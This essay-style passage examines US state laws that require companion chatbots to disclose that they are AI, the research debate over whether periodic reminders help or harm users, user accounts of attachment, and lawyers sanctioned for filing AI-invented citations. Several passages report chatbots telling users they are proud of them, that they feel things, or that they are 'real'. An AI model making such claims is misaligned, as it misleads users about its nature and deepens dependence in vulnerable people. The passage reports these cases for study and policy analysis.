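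Weizenbaum's story about his secretary shows that someone may want to say private things to a program while knowing that it is one, and users of today's chatbots say the same about themselves. The story doesn't support his conclusion that even a short time with a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Nothing in it suggests that she thought ELIZA understood her, and she may have wanted privacy from her employer, as anyone writing a diary would. Her own account does not survive.

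### What the laws on companion chatbots require

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all 12 US state laws on these products require an identity disclosure, and some require it repeatedly. New York and California differ considerably on who must receive it.

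| Law | Who must be told | When |
|---|---|---|
| New York, in force | Every user | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours |
| California, in force | Any user, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human | No interval set |
| California, in force until the end of 2026 | Users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break |
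| California, from July 2027 | Children | "Periodically" during long conversations |

New York's rule, a single sentence in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), only requires the notice to state that the user is not communicating with a human. Another State Senate bill text would have required the notice to add that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". Some descriptions of the law still include those words, but the enacted section does not.

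LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contains California's current rules. Under them, an adult who chooses a companion from a menu of AI characters would probably get no notice, since a reasonable person would not be misled. The replacement, known as Adam's Law, deletes the three-hour rule for minors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must give them periodic notices in language suited to their age and, by default, end a session after an hour. Operators that do not determine users' ages must apply these protections to everyone.

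Eichen and Leong (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its duties start on 1 July. The deletion has no later start date, so California law seems to require no regular reminders for children during those six months.

### The argument against reminders

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, criticised mandatory reminders that chatbots are not human in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary of the paper, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, people in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions are not human and become attached anyway. On this view, reminders fail because people already know what they are talking to. Identity labels may fail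 in short conversations for the same reason, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that 98% of people in such conversations knew without a label.

The two researchers also expect some reminders to do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human, and so will not judge them, tease them or tell everyone at school. Reminding them that it is not human might encourage them to confide more, which tends to deepen attachment. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo points out that confiding also carries a privacy risk, because companion platforms are not bound by the confidentiality rules that apply to therapists.

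A reminder could also hurt someone who feels that the chatbot is all they have. The researchers fear that a reminder could even contribute to suicidal thoughts in a person who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. Campos-Castillo refers to a young person's final message expressing that wish. The message is evidence that someone can have the wish, but not that a reminder can cause it.

It is hard to see why a reminder would make users confide more or feel lonelier if it tells them nothing new. Both parts of this argument can be true if the reminder brings a known fact to mind when the user was not thinking about it. But such a reminder might also weaken an attachment, as legislators hope. So the finding that users already know doesn't show whether reminders help or harm.

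No trial has measured the predicted harm or the hoped-for benefit. Campos-Castillo says that the policy lacks strong evidence and calls for research on wording and timing. The closest experiments found that a plain AI banner made no clear difference to people's trust in a flattering chatbot, and that people felt less heard once they believed an AI had written a supportive reply. The second result fits the prediction of distress, but losing some comfort from a single reply is very different from being reminded that a companion of two years is an AI.

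Differences between state laws could provide better evidence. New York requires companion apps to remind adults every three hours that they are talking to an AI, but California doesn't require this for most adults. Unless companies apply New York's rule everywhere, researchers could compare how time spent on the apps, loneliness and crisis referrals changed among heavy users in the two states.

### What users report

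Users' own accounts fairly consistently support the claim that people confide in AI because it is a machine. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven undergraduates about ChatGPT. The students valued being able to talk without being judged, and disclosed personal matters while recognising its limits as a relationship partner. A user review quoted in *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* praised an AI that the reviewer could consult 20 times a day without "overburdening my friends or family". A notice that the AI is not human would only remind that reviewer of what they liked about it.

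Knowing how the system works does not always prevent a strong reaction to it. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes a woman who modelled an AI companion on a man she was in love with, and wrote into its instructions that he did not like her. When the companion turned her down, she felt that the real man was rejecting her again. Disclosing the companion's intent would have given her no new information, since she had written the instruction herself. Another participant in the study suspected that her companion's empathy was not genuine, but she said "I feel respected during our interactions", and this feeling made her more willing to talk to it.

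These two women's reactions are good examples of what Gendler calls alief, an automatic response that persists despite a contrary belief. The first woman's reaction might equally be explained by memory, since a cruel line in an old letter can hurt a reader who knows the letter is not a person.

Users also report the sadness that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told a chatbot about personal difficulties and was sad to be confiding in a machine, explaining that "it feels like I have no one else". Reminders that the chatbot is a machine might bring on this sadness more often, but removing them would not give the participant someone else to confide in.

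*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by Character.AI users, found emotional attachment in about a fifth of them. In one case, the chatbot's claims to be "real" made the user want it to be real, and knowing it was artificial then became painful. This suggests stopping chatbots from claiming to be real, which is a different remedy from adding or dropping reminders that they are artificial.

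Some of the worst distress has little to do with whether the companion is human. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Laestadius and colleagues, in which people who had become emotionally dependent on Replika reported intense feelings of loss when company policies or technical changes abruptly altered or ended the relationship. New users would learn of that risk from a notice that "this companion may change or disappear without warning", but not from "You are not talking to a human".

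All these accounts come from people who chose to talk or write about their chatbots, and the smaller studies include only a handful of people. The accounts show that someone can know the truth about a chatbot and still be attached to it, but not how often this happens. A calm interview also may not capture what a person has in mind three hours into a conversation at night.

### The case for reminders

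The better arguments for reminding users that they are talking to an AI accept that users already know this. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told Gothamist in *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". He values the reminder more for the interruption than for the information. If he is right, a notice that only suggested a break might work about as well, and researchers could test that by comparing the two wordings.

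*Generative Confidants* (2026) combined diaries and interviews with transcripts of people's conversations with AI about their emotions. Many participants described a believable illusion of talking to another person, and the transcripts show that some of it came from what the AI said about itself. It told one user "I'm so damn proud of you" and told another that it felt something in its bones. A notice that the speaker is not human does not contradict such statements, because a user can accept that it is a machine and still believe that it is proud of them. The sentence about emotion that New York's law lacks would at least have contradicted them.

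Supporters and critics of reminders disagree most sharply about timing. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on social chatbots, argues that a single disclosure may not prevent attachment and suggests reminders during emotionally charged exchanges. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, also say that periodic reminders might be limited to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most likely to hurt in those conversations, at least if the user is lonely. New York's reminders come every three hours regardless of the subject, so on either view some will come at the wrong time.

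Some users do lose track of what they are talking to. *Technological folie à deux* discusses reports of delusional thinking linked to emotional relationships with chatbots, and suggests that the risk is higher for people whose mental illness affects how they revise beliefs or test them against reality. Such users may be rare, but the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots. One in a thousand of those chatbot users would be more than 100,000 people.

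These users are the strongest reason not to assume that everyone already knows. It is less clear whether a reminder would help them. Someone who has trouble revising beliefs may dismiss it, and someone who thinks a conscious being is trapped in the software can agree that it isn't human without giving up that belief.

Legislators are starting to regulate what chatbots tell children. From July 2027, California will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, sentient or capable of emotion. A New York law signed in October 2026 will, from January, prohibit chatbots from suggesting to under-18s that they are real people with emotions or an actual relationship with the child, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). These rules don't rely on a child remembering a notice while the chatbot contradicts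 it.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Unlike attachment to a companion, citing a court case that does not exist is always a mistake. It is also easy to avoid, because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes. In 2023, lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, submitted a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A New York judge fined them and their firm $5,000, and the story received wide publicity. The lawyer who did the research swore that he had been "unaware of the possibility that its content could be false".

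In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawsuit over violence in an Alabama prison, a partner at a large firm added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, although the firm had warned its lawyers about the risk. In July 2025 the judge removed three lawyers from the case. She reasoned that if fines and public embarrassment were effective, there would be fewer such cases to cite.

By November 2025, a database maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 legal decisions from around the world that involved material invented by AI. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, who may never have heard of the sanctions for submitting such material.

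The judge's inference does not follow from the count, however. The number of recorded cases is the number of filings prepared with AI, multiplied by the share that contain invented citations and by the share of those that someone catches and a court records. Suppose that all three changed after the first sanctions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
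| Share with invented citations | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Share of those caught and recorded | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 300 |

In this invented example, the warnings halved the error rate, but the count still rose fifteenfold. The real figures could also be worse. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, and opponents and judges have become much more likely to look for false citations. The database also doesn't include lawyers who read about *Mata* and checked every case.

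Lawyers' statements about what they knew are also weak evidence, because they make them to a judge who is deciding whether to punish them, and ignorance sounds better than indifference. The Alabama case is more informative here than the New York one because the firm's warnings existed before anything went wrong. It shows that a warning can fail even when the recipient is an expert, checking is easy and a career is at risk. Short experiments that test error warnings on volunteers cannot show this.

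### What such reports add to experiments

The participants who judged used-car prices were paid the same whatever they decided, and most people in chatbot experiments talk for a few minutes to a system they did not choose. Outside these experiments, lawyers risk sanctions, and companion users may spend years with one chatbot. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an Aalto University study of AI companions' effects over two years, which found that emotional reliance can deepen gradually, in stages like those of a human relationship. A single-session experiment would miss both this gradual deepening and the grief of users whose companion changes after an update.

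Researchers and courts find the people in these interviews and case reports because knowing the truth did not protect them. Someone who tried a companion app, remembered that it was software and lost interest is unlikely to post about it in a forum for its users. To measure the effect of knowing, researchers would have to include people like that, and compare everyone who knew with similar people who didn't.
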